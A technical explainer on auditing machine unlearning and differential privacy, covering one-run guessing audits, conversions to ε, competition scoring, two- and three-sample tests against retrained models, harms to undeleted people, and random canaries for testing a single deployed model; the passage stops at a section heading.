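Steinke and colleagues get more out of each run by planting many records at once. The auditor tosses a fair coin for each of, say, 100 records to decide whether it goes into the training set. After a single training run, the auditor guesses each toss from the model, usually by checking how well the model fits the record. If the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with δ at zero, each guess is right with probability at most

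$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

whatever the other guesses turned out to be. The number of correct guesses is therefore no larger, in distribution, than the number of heads from a coin with that bias. If ε is 1.1, the limit is 75 per cent. An auditor who gets 90 out of 100 right can conclude that ε is at least 1.6, and one who gets all 100 right that it is at least 3.5.

Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4. An auditor with access to the parameters during training obtained a lower bound of 1.8 on ε from one run. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) still uses the same scheme, and *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) works out when a single run can suffice.

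### Guessing which records the company deleted

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo adapt this idea to deletion. The auditor starts with a retain set and four other batches of data, A, B, C and D. The auditor picks two of the four at random, say A and C, and trains a model on the retain set plus those two. The unlearning algorithm then deletes A and C. If deletion worked perfectly, a guess at which of the six possible pairs the auditor picked would be right one time in six.

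The auditor bases its guesses on 50 calibration runs, in which it measures how confident the unlearned model is about each record. It fits one bell curve to the confidence values from runs in which the record was trained on and then deleted, and another to those from runs in which the record was never used. In new runs, the auditor guesses according to which curve better fits the model's confidence. It may abstain on doubtful batches, but must label equal numbers "deleted" and "never used". The score $V$ is the number of correct guesses out of $r$, averaged over $L$ runs.

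The auditor also knows the starting parameters and the order in which training used the records. An ordinary outsider would not, but the guarantees of the certified methods in the study are meant to hold even against someone who does.

The guarantee being tested is slightly more lenient than the one used so far. The unlearned model has to resemble the output of some procedure that sees only the retain set. That procedure doesn't have to be full retraining, so an algorithm that replaced every model with the same useless one would pass.

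### From correct guesses to ε

The guarantee limits how far an unlearned model can differ from the reference procedure, but the auditor compares unlearned models with each other. Suppose ε is 1, which allows probabilities to differ from the reference by a factor of e, and some event has a 10 per cent chance under the reference procedure. Its chance could be as high as 27 per cent after the deletion of A and C, and as low as 3.7 per cent after the deletion of B and D. These differ by a factor of e², or about 7.4. An algorithm with guarantee ε can therefore differ by up to 2ε between two deletion choices, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues calculate a bound for this difference and halve it.

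If there are $N$ equally likely choices, the auditor names the right one with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+N-1}.$$

With six pairs and ε at 0.5, this is 35 per cent. An auditor who named the right pair in all of ten runs could conclude that ε is at least 1.3, whereas ten error-free runs of the pairwise method gave a lower bound of zero. The advantage grows with the number of batches, because a lucky guess is much less likely to be correct when there are many choices.

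Most scores are not perfect, so the method also needs a limit for partly correct answers. Let $P_0(u)$ be the chance of getting exactly $u$ guesses right blindly. Then

$$\Pr[V=u]\;\le\;P_0(u)\cdot\frac{N e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+N-1}.$$

When $N$ is very large, the fraction is approximately e^(2ε). The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, uses this fraction to limit the probability of the observed average over $L$ runs. The auditor reports the largest ε for which that probability is at most 5 per cent.

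All of this assumes δ = 0. A positive δ enters the calculation once for every answer the auditor might have given. With 4,500 batches and 3,000 guesses, the number of possible answers has more than 1,900 digits, so even a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the result meaningless.

ε_LB is a lower bound on ε at δ = 0, but certified methods usually add noise from a bell curve and carry a small positive δ. The ratio between two bell curves with different centres grows without limit in the tails, so such noise gives no finite ε at δ = 0. A large ε_LB therefore would not strictly refute a certificate with a positive δ, and a small one cannot be close to the true value at δ = 0, which is infinite unless there is no difference for the noise to hide. For these methods, ε_LB is best read as a measure of how much trace of the deleted data the auditor found.

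The restriction seems avoidable. The reference model does not depend on the auditor's choice, so the chance of reaching a given score on it is exactly the chance of doing so blindly. The guarantee then implies

$$\Pr[V\ge v]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P_0[V\ge v]+\delta ,$$

which needs no halving and allows a positive δ. If an auditor got 2,000 of 3,000 guesses right in each of ten runs, the published conversion would give a bound of about 85. The direct comparison would give at least 169, even with δ at 0.01. Sarmasarkar and colleagues do not use it, and leave positive values of δ to future work.

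### Results on images and text

For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the candidates for deletion were 4,500 training images. When auditing methods without a valid certificate, Sarmasarkar and colleagues treated each image as its own batch, guessed 3,000 of them, and used ten runs after the calibration. The other dataset was Shakespeare's plays, on which they trained a small network to predict the next character of text. The candidates were 400 passages spoken by 33 roles, and the auditor guessed 100 of them.

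The tests covered several common unlearning methods. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set and relies on the network to forget the rest. Gradient ascent first takes steps that make the model worse on the forget set, then fine-tunes. The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the training loss to correct the parameters, and adds noise.

The table gives the lower bounds for randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images and for Shakespeare. The paper does not report the percentages of correct guesses, but readers can calculate them by reversing its conversion.

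| Method | CIFAR-100: ε at least | Correct guesses | Shakespeare: ε at least | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 66% | 16.1 | 88% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.5 | 66% | 0.17 | 56% |
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 71% | 4.2 | 70% |

The proof for the Hessian-based method assumes a convex loss, which is shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the bound of 142.5 shows that a company could not rely on the certificate for this network. Sarmasarkar and colleagues consider this the clearest demonstration of their audit's usefulness.

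The bound of 142.5 is so large because the guarantee covers the deletion of all 2,250 images at once, and small traces of each add up. It means that some outcome is at least 10⁶¹ times as likely as it should be, even though the auditor got only 71 per cent of the guesses right, compared with 50 per cent for blind guessing. By the formula that Steinke and colleagues use for single records, 71 per cent corresponds to an ε of about 0.9.

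Bounds from different datasets are not comparable either, because they depend on the number of guesses in each run. The Hessian-based method left about equally recognisable traces on CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare, yet its bound is 142.5 on CIFAR-100, with 3,000 guesses per run, and 4.2 on Shakespeare, with 100. Fine-tuning also has a much lower bound on Shakespeare, although the auditor guessed far better on that dataset.

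The bound also depended on which images were candidates for deletion. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues drew them from classes largely absent from the retain set, the bound for the Hessian-based method fell from 142.5 to 10, while the bounds for fine-tuning and gradient ascent stayed at 84 and 86. They also tried alternating between ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. This gave bounds of about 100 with random images and between 0 and 66 with images from the largely absent classes, where the bound was lowest when the ascent steps were most frequent.

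Gradient ascent was almost undetectable on Shakespeare, with a bound of 0.17, perhaps partly because its steps were 50 times as large as on CIFAR-100. But a weak trace remained, since 56 per cent of 1,000 guesses were correct, more than luck would plausibly produce.

### Does a bound near zero mean that deletion worked?

Sarmasarkar and colleagues contrast these results with those of two certified methods. Model clipping shrinks the parameters, adds noise over many training steps and then fine-tunes. Its bounds were approximately zero at every setting. The bounds were also small for rewind-to-delete, which goes back to an earlier copy of the model, trains it on the retain set and adds noise at the end.

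One of the model clipping settings had a certified ε of 100,000, which guarantees practically no protection. Either the method deletes data far more thoroughly than its proof guarantees, or the auditor missed remaining traces of the deleted data.

The same question came up in differential privacy. Nasr and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 4 by checking how well it fitted an ordinary record, and obtained a lower bound on ε of only 0.31. Either the proof was loose or the attack was weak. When they let the auditor choose the dataset and tamper with individual training steps, the lower bound matched the proven value, so the first attack had been weak. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, later obtained a lower bound of 6.95 on a sample of CIFAR-10 at a proven ε of 10. They had no access to the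 model's inner workings, but started the training from deliberately unfavourable parameters. According to *UniAud* (2025), one-run audits without inside access are still much looser than those with it and may understate the risk.

The audit was probably weak here too. For the certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the 4,500 images into six batches of 750, which gives 20 possible choices. Even if the auditor had guessed every batch correctly in all 100 runs, the bound on ε would have been about 3.2. The audit could therefore have refuted a claim that ε was 1, but not a claim that it was 10 or 100,000.

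The conversion also gives a much weaker bound than the evidence supports when scores are middling. Suppose the auditor averages four correct guesses out of six over 100 runs. Sustaining that average in the long run would require an ε of at least about 1.2, but the published conversion gives a lower bound of only 0.13. The bound is weak because the conversion multiplies the probability of getting each score by blind guessing by the same factor, even though the probabilities of all the scores cannot add up to more than one.

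The certified and uncertified methods were tested with different batch sizes, which makes the contrast between them look sharper than it is. For gradient ascent on CIFAR-100, the highest bound fell from 90 with single images to 65 with batches of ten, 13 with batches of 100 and 1.3 with batches of 500. In batches of 750, an uncertified method might also have looked harmless. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used the larger batches because noise makes it nearly impossible to recognise a single deleted image, and they also used a stronger guessing method that considers all six batches together.

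The setting with the certified ε of 100,000 provides a further clue. The certificate requires 4,041 noisy steps, yet the bound was already zero after one. At that point the algorithm has shrunk the parameters, treated as one vector, to a length of at most 0.225. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of a few hundred thousand parameters, which makes a noise vector about 0.5 long. A network in that state probably classifies images nearly at random, so its confidence reveals little. Someone who could read the parameters might learn much more. Two shrunken models that differed by 5 per cent of their length would be 11 standard deviations apart, unless noise added before the shrinking had already hidden the difference.

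A bound near zero can also come from a model that has little left to reveal. To keep the noise for rewind-to-delete manageable, Sarmasarkar and colleagues had to use a training procedure that produced a model with an accuracy of only about 4 per cent, where random guessing would give 1 per cent. They also increased the noise in the Hessian-based method:

| Noise per parameter | ε at least | Test accuracy |
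|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 19% |

The last version passes the audit almost as well as the certified methods, but nobody would want to use it.

### A check on simpler problems

To find out how much of the gap was due to the audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues turned to convex problems, where the effect of a deletion is easier to calculate. They compared models after deletion of a forget set with models that had nothing to delete, so they did not need to halve the result. They used the pairwise formula and read the parameters directly.

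One method, output perturbation, adds noise to the finished model. At certified values of 1, 5, 10 and 20, its lower bounds were 0.39, 1.45, 2.50 and 4.43. They rose with the certified value and stayed within a factor of about five of it. The other method, Perturbed Newton, applies a curvature-based correction and then adds noise. Its bounds also rose with the certified value but were much lower relative to it: 1.47 at 50, 3.74 at 200 and 10.2 at 800.

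Both series level off at about 10.2, and this is a limit of the audit. With about 100,000 test points from each of the two sets and no errors, the pairwise formula cannot give a higher number.

The amount of noise that Perturbed Newton adds can explain its low bounds, even without weak guessing. The method adds enough noise to cover the largest error its proof allows, but the actual error can be much smaller. In the problem that Sarmasarkar and colleagues constructed to come as close as possible to that worst case, the actual error was 22 per cent of the allowed amount. For another type of loss, it was 0.003 per cent, and the audit gave a bound of zero. A certified ε can therefore be far too pessimistic, and this may also be true of model clipping.

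Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained 50 models of each kind, fitted bell curves to their parameters and drew the test points from those curves instead of training new models. The confidence level therefore applies to the fitted curves, not to the algorithm. With one parameter, chance alone would typically separate the centres of two such curves by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to produce a bound of about 0.16 where there is no difference. This effect matters for the smallest values but not for the overall pattern.

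These experiments show that the general approach works when the auditor can read the parameters of a very simple model and draw as many test points as needed. They do not show that an auditor who sees only a neural network's confidence, with six batches and 100 runs, would notice a serious failure. The large bounds for fine-tuning, gradient ascent and the Hessian-based method are solid evidence that those methods leave traces of the deleted data. The bounds of zero for model clipping are consistent with excellent deletion, but also with much worse deletion.

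Better audits of this kind would take a lot of computing time. Each cycle of training and deletion took 45 minutes to an hour on one graphics processor. One audit of a certified method needed about 1,100 cycles, or more than a month of processor time, mostly because calibrating the guesses took 50 cycles for each of the 20 choices.

### An estimate for every deleted record

The organisers of a 2023 competition on unlearning at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, measured ε separately for each deleted record. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The 1,121 teams started with a network that estimates people's ages from photographs and had to make it forget some of those people in at most about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

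The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each deleted photograph, they recorded every model's confidence in the correct age group. They looked for the cutoff, or pair of cutoffs, that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones, and converted the two error rates into ε with the pairwise formula. This method compares unlearning directly with full retraining, so it can detect damage that doesn't depend on which records the company deletes.

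These numbers are estimates, not lower bounds. The organisers put the observed error rates into the formula without allowing for sampling error, and they kept the largest ε from many cutoffs tried on the same models. Even with perfect unlearning, a search over every possible cutoff would by chance give more than a fifth of the photographs an estimate of 1.1 or higher. The organisers also discarded any cutoff at which exactly one of the error rates was zero, because they considered such results an artefact of having too few models.

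These flaws matter less for ranking the entries, because they affect all of them. Triantafillou and colleagues found that the order of the leading methods hardly changed under several more careful versions of the evaluation. The main exception was the version that needed the least computation, which the competition had used. It started all 512 runs of an entry from the same trained model, and this made one of the less random methods look worse than it was.

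They also compared their score with a simpler and very common measure, the difference in accuracy on the forget set between the unlearned and retrained models. Several methods with similar accuracy differences had very different scores. Two sets of models can be equally accurate on average and still be easy to tell apart on individual photographs.

An evaluation that requires hundreds of retrained models takes far more computation than the single retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a company could test an algorithm once and then reuse it, but only with strong evidence that it performs equally well on other forget sets and datasets.

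The organisers gave each photograph points, halved the points for every additional 0.5 of ε, and averaged over the forget set to get one score per entry. They had considered using the worst photograph instead, but many methods were about equally bad in the worst case, which made them hard to rank. The average is more useful for a competition than for the people who asked for deletion, because an algorithm that forgot 99 people perfectly but completely failed to forget the hundredth would lose only 1 per cent of its score for forgetting.

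## Is full retraining the right comparison?

The sub-model test needed no retrained models, because its null value followed from symmetry. Most other tests compare unlearned models with retrained ones, usually on one property, such as accuracy below a cutoff. An auditor who doesn't know which property to look at can use a two-sample test to compare the two groups as a whole. But a sensitive two-sample test may also reject models that never saw the deleted data, which raises the question of whether retraining is the right standard.

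### Comparing two groups of models

The auditor produces many models by unlearning and many by full retraining, and summarises each one with a few numbers, such as its confidence on the deleted images. The null hypothesis is that both groups come from the same distribution. To test it, the auditor needs a measure of the distance between the groups and a threshold for rejection.

One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that is close to 1 when two models have similar numbers and close to 0 when they don't. With $x$ for unlearned models, $y$ for retrained ones, and bars for averages over pairs of different models,

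$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)} .$$

If the two distributions are the same, models resemble the other group as much as their own, and the result is close to zero.

To set the threshold, the auditor pools all the models, splits them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance again. Doing this 999 times gives 1,000 distances, including the real one. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "unlearned" and "retrained" are interchangeable, so the real distance is equally likely to have any rank. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the real distance is among the 50 largest, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent however few models there are.

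With small groups, though, the test may be unable to reject the null hypothesis. Three models of each kind can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if every unlearned model is more confident than every retrained one, swapping the two groups gives an equally large gap, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10 per cent. With four of each kind there are 70 splits, and the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or 2.9 per cent.

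### The hockey-stick divergence

The MMD test can only refute perfect equality. To test a guarantee that allows some difference, Mónica Ribero, Antonin Schrab and Arthur Gretton use another distance in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, the hockey-stick divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and a number $\gamma\ge 1$, it is the largest value over all events $E$ of

$$P(E)-\gamma\,Q(E).$$

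The divergence is never negative, because an impossible event gives zero. If γ = e^ε, the divergence is zero exactly when $P(E)\le e^{\varepsilon}Q(E)$ for every event. The two-sided guarantee with δ = 0 therefore holds exactly when the divergence is zero in both directions. If the divergence is positive in one direction, its value is the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds in that direction.

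Suppose an event happens in 30 per cent of unlearned models and 10 per cent of retrained ones. At ε = 0 it contributes 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so the guarantee fails. At ε = 1 it contributes 0.30 − 0.272 = 0.028, still a violation. At ε = 1.1 the result is negative, so this event no longer violates the guarantee.

The worst event consists of all outcomes that are at least γ times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$, so the auditor doesn't have to search through all events. The test estimates this likelihood ratio from some of the models, then counts how often the remaining models fall in the region where it exceeds γ.

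### Honest retraining fails the test

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and had it forget ten randomly chosen images. They tried simplified versions of fine-tuning and three other methods:

- Pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the forget set.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) pulls parameters that matter mainly for the forget set back towards their values before training.
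- Random labelling trains the network on the forget set with random labels, then fine-tunes it.

They also retrained from scratch without the ten images, but with different training settings. One version made five passes through the data instead of ten, and the other used batches of 256 images instead of 128. With 5,000 models of each kind, they could run every test ten times on separate groups of 500. The table shows how many of the ten runs rejected. The last column is for a different test, described below.

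| Procedure | Hockey-stick, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pruning | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| SSD | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Random labelling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining, half as many passes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Retraining, larger batches | 10 | 4 | 0 |

At ε = 0, the hockey-stick test and MMD both rejected everything. (KALE, another distance in the study, missed most of the differences, so a pass can also mean the auditor chose an insensitive distance.) At ε = 0.1, the shorter retraining failed every time, while pruning and SSD, which only edit the old model, nearly always passed.

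This happens because the null hypothesis specifies one training recipe, so the test can reject for differences unrelated to the ten images. Those images are a tiny part of the training set, whereas halving the number of passes through the data can change every prediction the network makes. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) calls these rejections false positives. Strictly speaking, they are correct, since the models do differ from the benchmark, but someone who asked for their photograph to be deleted doesn't care how many times the company trains on the remaining photographs.

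The results at ε = 0.1 are less reliable than those at ε = 0 because the proof that shuffling limits false alarms covers only identical distributions. At ε = 0.1 the null hypothesis also includes groups that differ slightly, and shuffling removes that difference, so the threshold may be too low. Still, if the false alarm rate were 5 per cent, four or more rejections in ten tests would have a probability of only about 1 in 1,000.

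Ribero and her co-authors suggest that a better null hypothesis would be that the unlearned models match *some* way of retraining without the deleted data. They consider testing this in practice an open problem. An auditor could try a list of retraining recipes and reject only if the models differ from all of them. That would keep false alarms at 5 per cent as long as the company's recipe was on the list, but the company could always say it had used one that wasn't.

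The set of permitted training recipes also needs a limit. If it includes a program that ignores its input and outputs the old model, even a company that deleted nothing satisfies the null hypothesis. Real recipes often depend on the deleted data, so admitting only recipes chosen without that data would exclude many of them. In *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, Junyi Ye distinguishes four levels of deletion for financial forecasts. The strictest also removes the data's influence on decisions such as the developers' choice of settings.

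### Closer to which model?

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton propose a three-sample test instead. It compares the unlearned models $U$ with both the retrained models $R$ and the original models $O$, which trained on everything. The null hypothesis is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(U,R)\;\le\;\mathrm{MMD}(U,O),$$

so the company passes unless its models are demonstrably closer to the originals. The test estimates both distances and rejects if the first exceeds the second by more than sampling error would explain. As the last column of the table shows, both kinds of honest retraining passed every time, as did random labelling, while fine-tuning, pruning and SSD always failed. The three authors warn that their versions of these methods were too simple for a ranking.

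A system can pass this test and still have a serious leak. Suppose the original models have an average confidence of 0.90 on a deleted photograph, the retrained models 0.50, and the unlearned models 0.69. The unlearned models pass because they are slightly closer to the retrained models than to the originals, although nearly half of the photograph's effect remains. If each group varies by only about 0.02, an observer could tell unlearned from retrained models almost without error. More data would not help the test detect the leak, because its null hypothesis is true.

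The test can still reject honest retraining. Suppose the company retrains without the photograph but for longer than the benchmark recipe, and the network becomes more confident about everything, averaging 0.75 on that photograph. Its average is then closer to that of the original models than to the benchmark's. Both variants in the experiment made half as many parameter updates as the benchmark, since doubling the batch size halves the number of updates per pass. This probably made the networks less confident and moved them away from the originals, so longer retraining would have been a harder case for the test.

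The results for pruning and SSD are puzzling because these methods nearly always passed the two-sample test at ε = 0.1, so they may be very close to retraining, yet they were closer still to the original. Possibly the original was also within ε = 0.1 of the retrained models, because deleting ten images hardly changes the model. In that case, being closer to the original would be little evidence of leakage. A two-sample test of the original models would have helped to settle this, but the published results don't include one. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, consider the unedited model an indispensable control. They show that for a class of well-behaved learning problems, deleting one record from $n$ changes a prediction by at most a constant divided by $n$.

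### Methods that cannot match retraining

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton also object to the two-sample test because some unlearning methods can't match retraining in general. They cite *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025), which studies "local" methods. These update the model using only the forget set, without information about the order in which the model learned its training data. Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text first and on safety examples later. The order matters because two models that went through the same stages in a different order have different parameters, even if they behave alike.

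Gradient ascent, which makes a model worse on the forget set step by step, magnifies such differences. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and its loss on the forget set is (θ − 5)². One training order produced θ = 4.0 and another produced 4.2. With a step size of 0.05, each step increases a model's distance from 5 by 10%, so the gap between the two models also grows by 10% per step, from 0.2 to 0.52 after ten steps and about 2.2 after 25. The two models therefore can't both stay close to the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression with many parameters, where the gap in predictions eventually grows exponentially.

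The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Gradient ascent on this loss keeps moving almost any model further from any target, so we should expect the method to fail after many steps. The theorem doesn't rule out a good stopping point for each model. It also assumes that both models have the same target. If full retraining means repeating the company's training stages in their original order without the deleted data, the two models have different targets and may legitimately differ.

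Yu and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with only a little unlearning. They took five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained each in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last. They then made each model unlearn the refusals for one pass through that data, using each of three local methods. With gradient ascent on the smallest Llama model, the log probability of the refusals fell by 7.9 when they had come first, 5.3 when second, 6.3 when third and 0.2 when last. By the published scores, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. For some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

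These experiments show that the result depends heavily on training history. They don't measure the distance from full retraining, because Yu and colleagues made no comparison with models retrained without the refusals. Their conclusions also don't cover methods that use the retain set, certified methods, or schemes such as SISA that prepare for deletion during training. Ribero goes further than the theorem when she writes that a model can never perfectly forget data through changes to its current settings. For example, a company can correct a published average exactly.

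### How much do retrained models differ from each other?

Even with a fixed recipe, a single retrained model is a poor reference. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts and retrained them without some of them. For nine facts in ten, two retrainings differed by no more than about 0.93 nats (units of log probability) in how well they predicted the fact. A smaller difference between the model being tested and one retrained model therefore means little.

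Yang and Yeung also checked whether the retrained models would pass a certificate that set fixed limits on side effects, including damage to retained facts. The retrained models passed in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. A threshold that genuine retraining almost never meets is useless, so the tolerance has to be based on the variation among retrained models.

Some unlearned models matched the retrained model on the exact phrasings from training, but predicted rephrased versions much better than a model that had never learned the facts. The average difference was 2.82 nats, about three times the retraining variation. The comparison with retraining missed this knowledge because it tested only the training phrasings.

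Auditors who use a group of retrained models also need to vary the starting point for unlearning. Researchers often run an unlearning method several times on one trained model, a habit that *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) criticises. If training contributes a variance of $a$ and unlearning a variance of $b$, the average over $I$ trained models with $J$ unlearning runs each has variance

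$$\frac{a}{I}+\frac{b}{IJ}.$$

With a single trained model, the first term stays at $a$ however many unlearning runs the auditor adds.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared networks made to forget one class of images with ten retrained networks. They measured how similarly the networks represent images internally, just before the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, another retrained network scored 0.80 against the ten on the deleted class. SSD scored 0.60 and another method, SCRUB, scored 0.52, although both got every image of the deleted class wrong, just as the retrained network did. They count a result outside the range of the retrained networks as evidence of incomplete forgetting, but don't treat a result inside it as proof of success.

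If auditors retrain every reference model with the same batch size and training length, a company that deleted the data properly could fail the test because it used different settings. Auditors could make this less likely by varying those settings across the reference models, but the reference range would then be wider, and a company could leave a larger trace of the deleted data without being noticed.

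Ye's study has the largest set of retrained references, with 3,200 pairs of models that forecast how much share prices will fluctuate. The pairs cover 320 settings with ten random seeds each. In each pair, one model was trained on all the data and the other without the deleted part, usually one year. This was feasible because each retraining took only 3 to 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

To find out whether an audit could detect deletion at all, Ye took the difference in average error on the deleted year between models trained with that year and models trained without it, then divided it by the spread between seeds. Across 100 settings, the result ranged from −0.4 to 14 and was below 2 in 17 of them. For calm market years, the two groups of models were often hard to tell apart. An audit that finds no difference in such a case can't show whether a company deleted the data.

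### The case for retraining

Defenders of full retraining as the benchmark point out that the obvious alternatives are worse. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to produce a model indistinguishable from a retrained one. Many evaluations of language models instead measure how badly the model answers questions about the deleted material. A model that refuses to answer gets an excellent score, even if paraphrasing the question or training the model a little further brings the material back. A retrained model may score worse, because it can still give partly correct answers based on other data.

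Suppose a company trained a model on someone's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission. If the model refuses to answer those problems, it may still have the general skill it learned from the solutions. Yoon and colleagues argue that the company may keep the skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it. Measures based only on the model's answers provide no such standard.

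Ye's results show what goes wrong without this standard. One group of models that never trained on 2020, the year of the Covid crash, still predicted that year well. The correlation between their predicted ranking of shares and the actual ranking was 0.51, compared with 0.55 for models that had trained on 2020. An unlearning method that pushed predictions for 2020 towards random noise moved the models away from the retrained ones, and their correlation on later data fell from 0.49 to as low as 0.42.

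Polat and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated data where records belong to families of near relatives. When a deleted record had no relatives left, the retrained model's squared error on it was typically 0.33 times the model's ordinary test error. With one relative left, the ratio was 0.04. They also prove that a company can't both promise that its model is close to a retrained one and make it fail on such records. If the retrained model has an average loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising the loss to 0.5 requires an ε of at least ln 5, or about 1.6.

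These arguments show that an auditor needs to know what a model would do without the deleted data, but not that the batch size should matter. The simplest remedy is for the company to record its complete training recipe before any deletion request arrives. A two-sample test against models retrained with that recipe is then fair, because the company chose the recipe. A company that later improves its training would have to keep the old recipe available for audits.

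### The people who remain

Even a company that retrains perfectly can harm people who never asked for deletion. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the median in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose a company has five salaries of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, and publishes the median, which is 40. Alice, who earns 60, asks for deletion, and the company recomputes the median from the remaining four. When the number of salaries is even, it publishes the lower of the two middle values, so the new median is 30 and Alice learns another person's salary.

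The leak could be due to the median, which always reveals somebody's exact value, rather than to retraining. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task for which a single answer is safe. The dataset contains ordinary records and some marker records that an attacker controls. The algorithm must give approximate answers to a batch of counting questions about the ordinary records, and the number of markers determines which batch. One batch of approximate answers reveals little about anyone, but as the attacker deletes markers, the algorithm has to answer new batches, and together the answers let the attacker reconstruct almost all the ordinary records. The markers can be a vanishingly small share of the dataset. Any algorithm that retrains and solves the task accurately after each deletion has to reveal these answers.

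The task is artificial, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim that existing unlearning algorithms are generally unsafe. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) explains the problem as one where retraining determines the published outputs, but privacy depends on what those outputs reveal.

Their proposed definition requires that an attacker learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first output and the deleted records already reveal. Formally, there must be a simulator, a procedure that is given only those two things and can imitate everything the company publishes later. For example, a company that publishes a sum with random noise added can subtract a person's value from the published figure when they leave. This satisfies the definition because anyone who knows the deleted value could do the same subtraction.

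Full retraining would compute the sum again with fresh noise. An attacker who deletes 99 records of their own, one at a time, then sees 100 noisy figures. By adding back the deleted values and averaging, the attacker reduces the noise to a tenth and gets a much better estimate of the other people's total. Yet after any fixed list of deletions, the latest figure has the same distribution under both procedures. Both therefore pass a two-sample test of that figure, even though one is riskier than the other.

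However, the new definition can't replace the comparison with retraining. Cohen and colleagues note that a company could publish the exact median once, ignore every deletion request, and still satisfy the definition.

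## Which tests can be run on a single deployed model?

Repeated trials show how a company's algorithm behaves in general, but someone who has asked for deletion wants to know about the one model the company is running. The company may have an excellent unlearning algorithm but have failed to run it on this request, and more trials of the algorithm would not reveal that failure. A test of the deployed model, however, gives little evidence about how the company will handle the next request.

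### Where the randomness comes from

A significance level is a probability, so something in the test has to be random. In the earlier tests the randomness came from repeated training, but a deployed model has already finished training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) works through the consequences for a writer who wants to prove that a company trained a model on her work. Her null hypothesis is that the company did not. An auditor of deletion has nearly the same null hypothesis, because a company that honoured a deletion request by retraining did not use the deleted record to train its current model.

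The obvious test compares the model's loss on the disputed record (how badly the model predicts it) with its loss on records that the company cannot have used. This test is unreliable because a model may predict a record well without having been trained on it. Suppose the loss is 0 on the disputed record and 1 on each of 1,000 others. If half of all models trained without the disputed record would still predict it perfectly, innocent companies would fail the test half the time. The 1,000 comparisons cannot rule this out, because they concern other records. The comparison is even less reliable if the other records are newer, since they may mention events that happened after the model's training data was collected.

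Zhang and colleagues' solution is for the owner of the data to supply the randomness. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later, it checks how well the model predicts the real number compared with the other numbers it might have drawn. If there are $N$ candidates, at most $k$ of them can rank among the $k$ best, so for a model that is independent of the draw,

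$$\Pr[\text{the real number ranks among the } k \text{ best}]\;\le\;\frac{k}{N}.$$

This holds for a single fixed model, however it behaves, because the probability comes from drawing the number at random and not from training. The site can draw 999 alternatives at random instead of ranking all billion candidates. If the real number ranks among the best ten of the 1,000, the p-value is at most 1 per cent.

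The model must not have learned the result of the random draw from other text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because many web articles mention him. The planted text, called a canary, should therefore be meaningless, so that nobody repeats it.

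An approximate unlearning method may push the model so far away from a deleted record that it predicts the real number conspicuously badly. Full retraining would not do this, so an auditor testing for a match with retraining should check whether the real number ranks unusually high or unusually low.

If the model produces the number, the evidence is even stronger. An auditor who gets one nine-digit number from each of 1,000 prompts would find the right one by luck in at most one in a million audits.

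### Marking records before training

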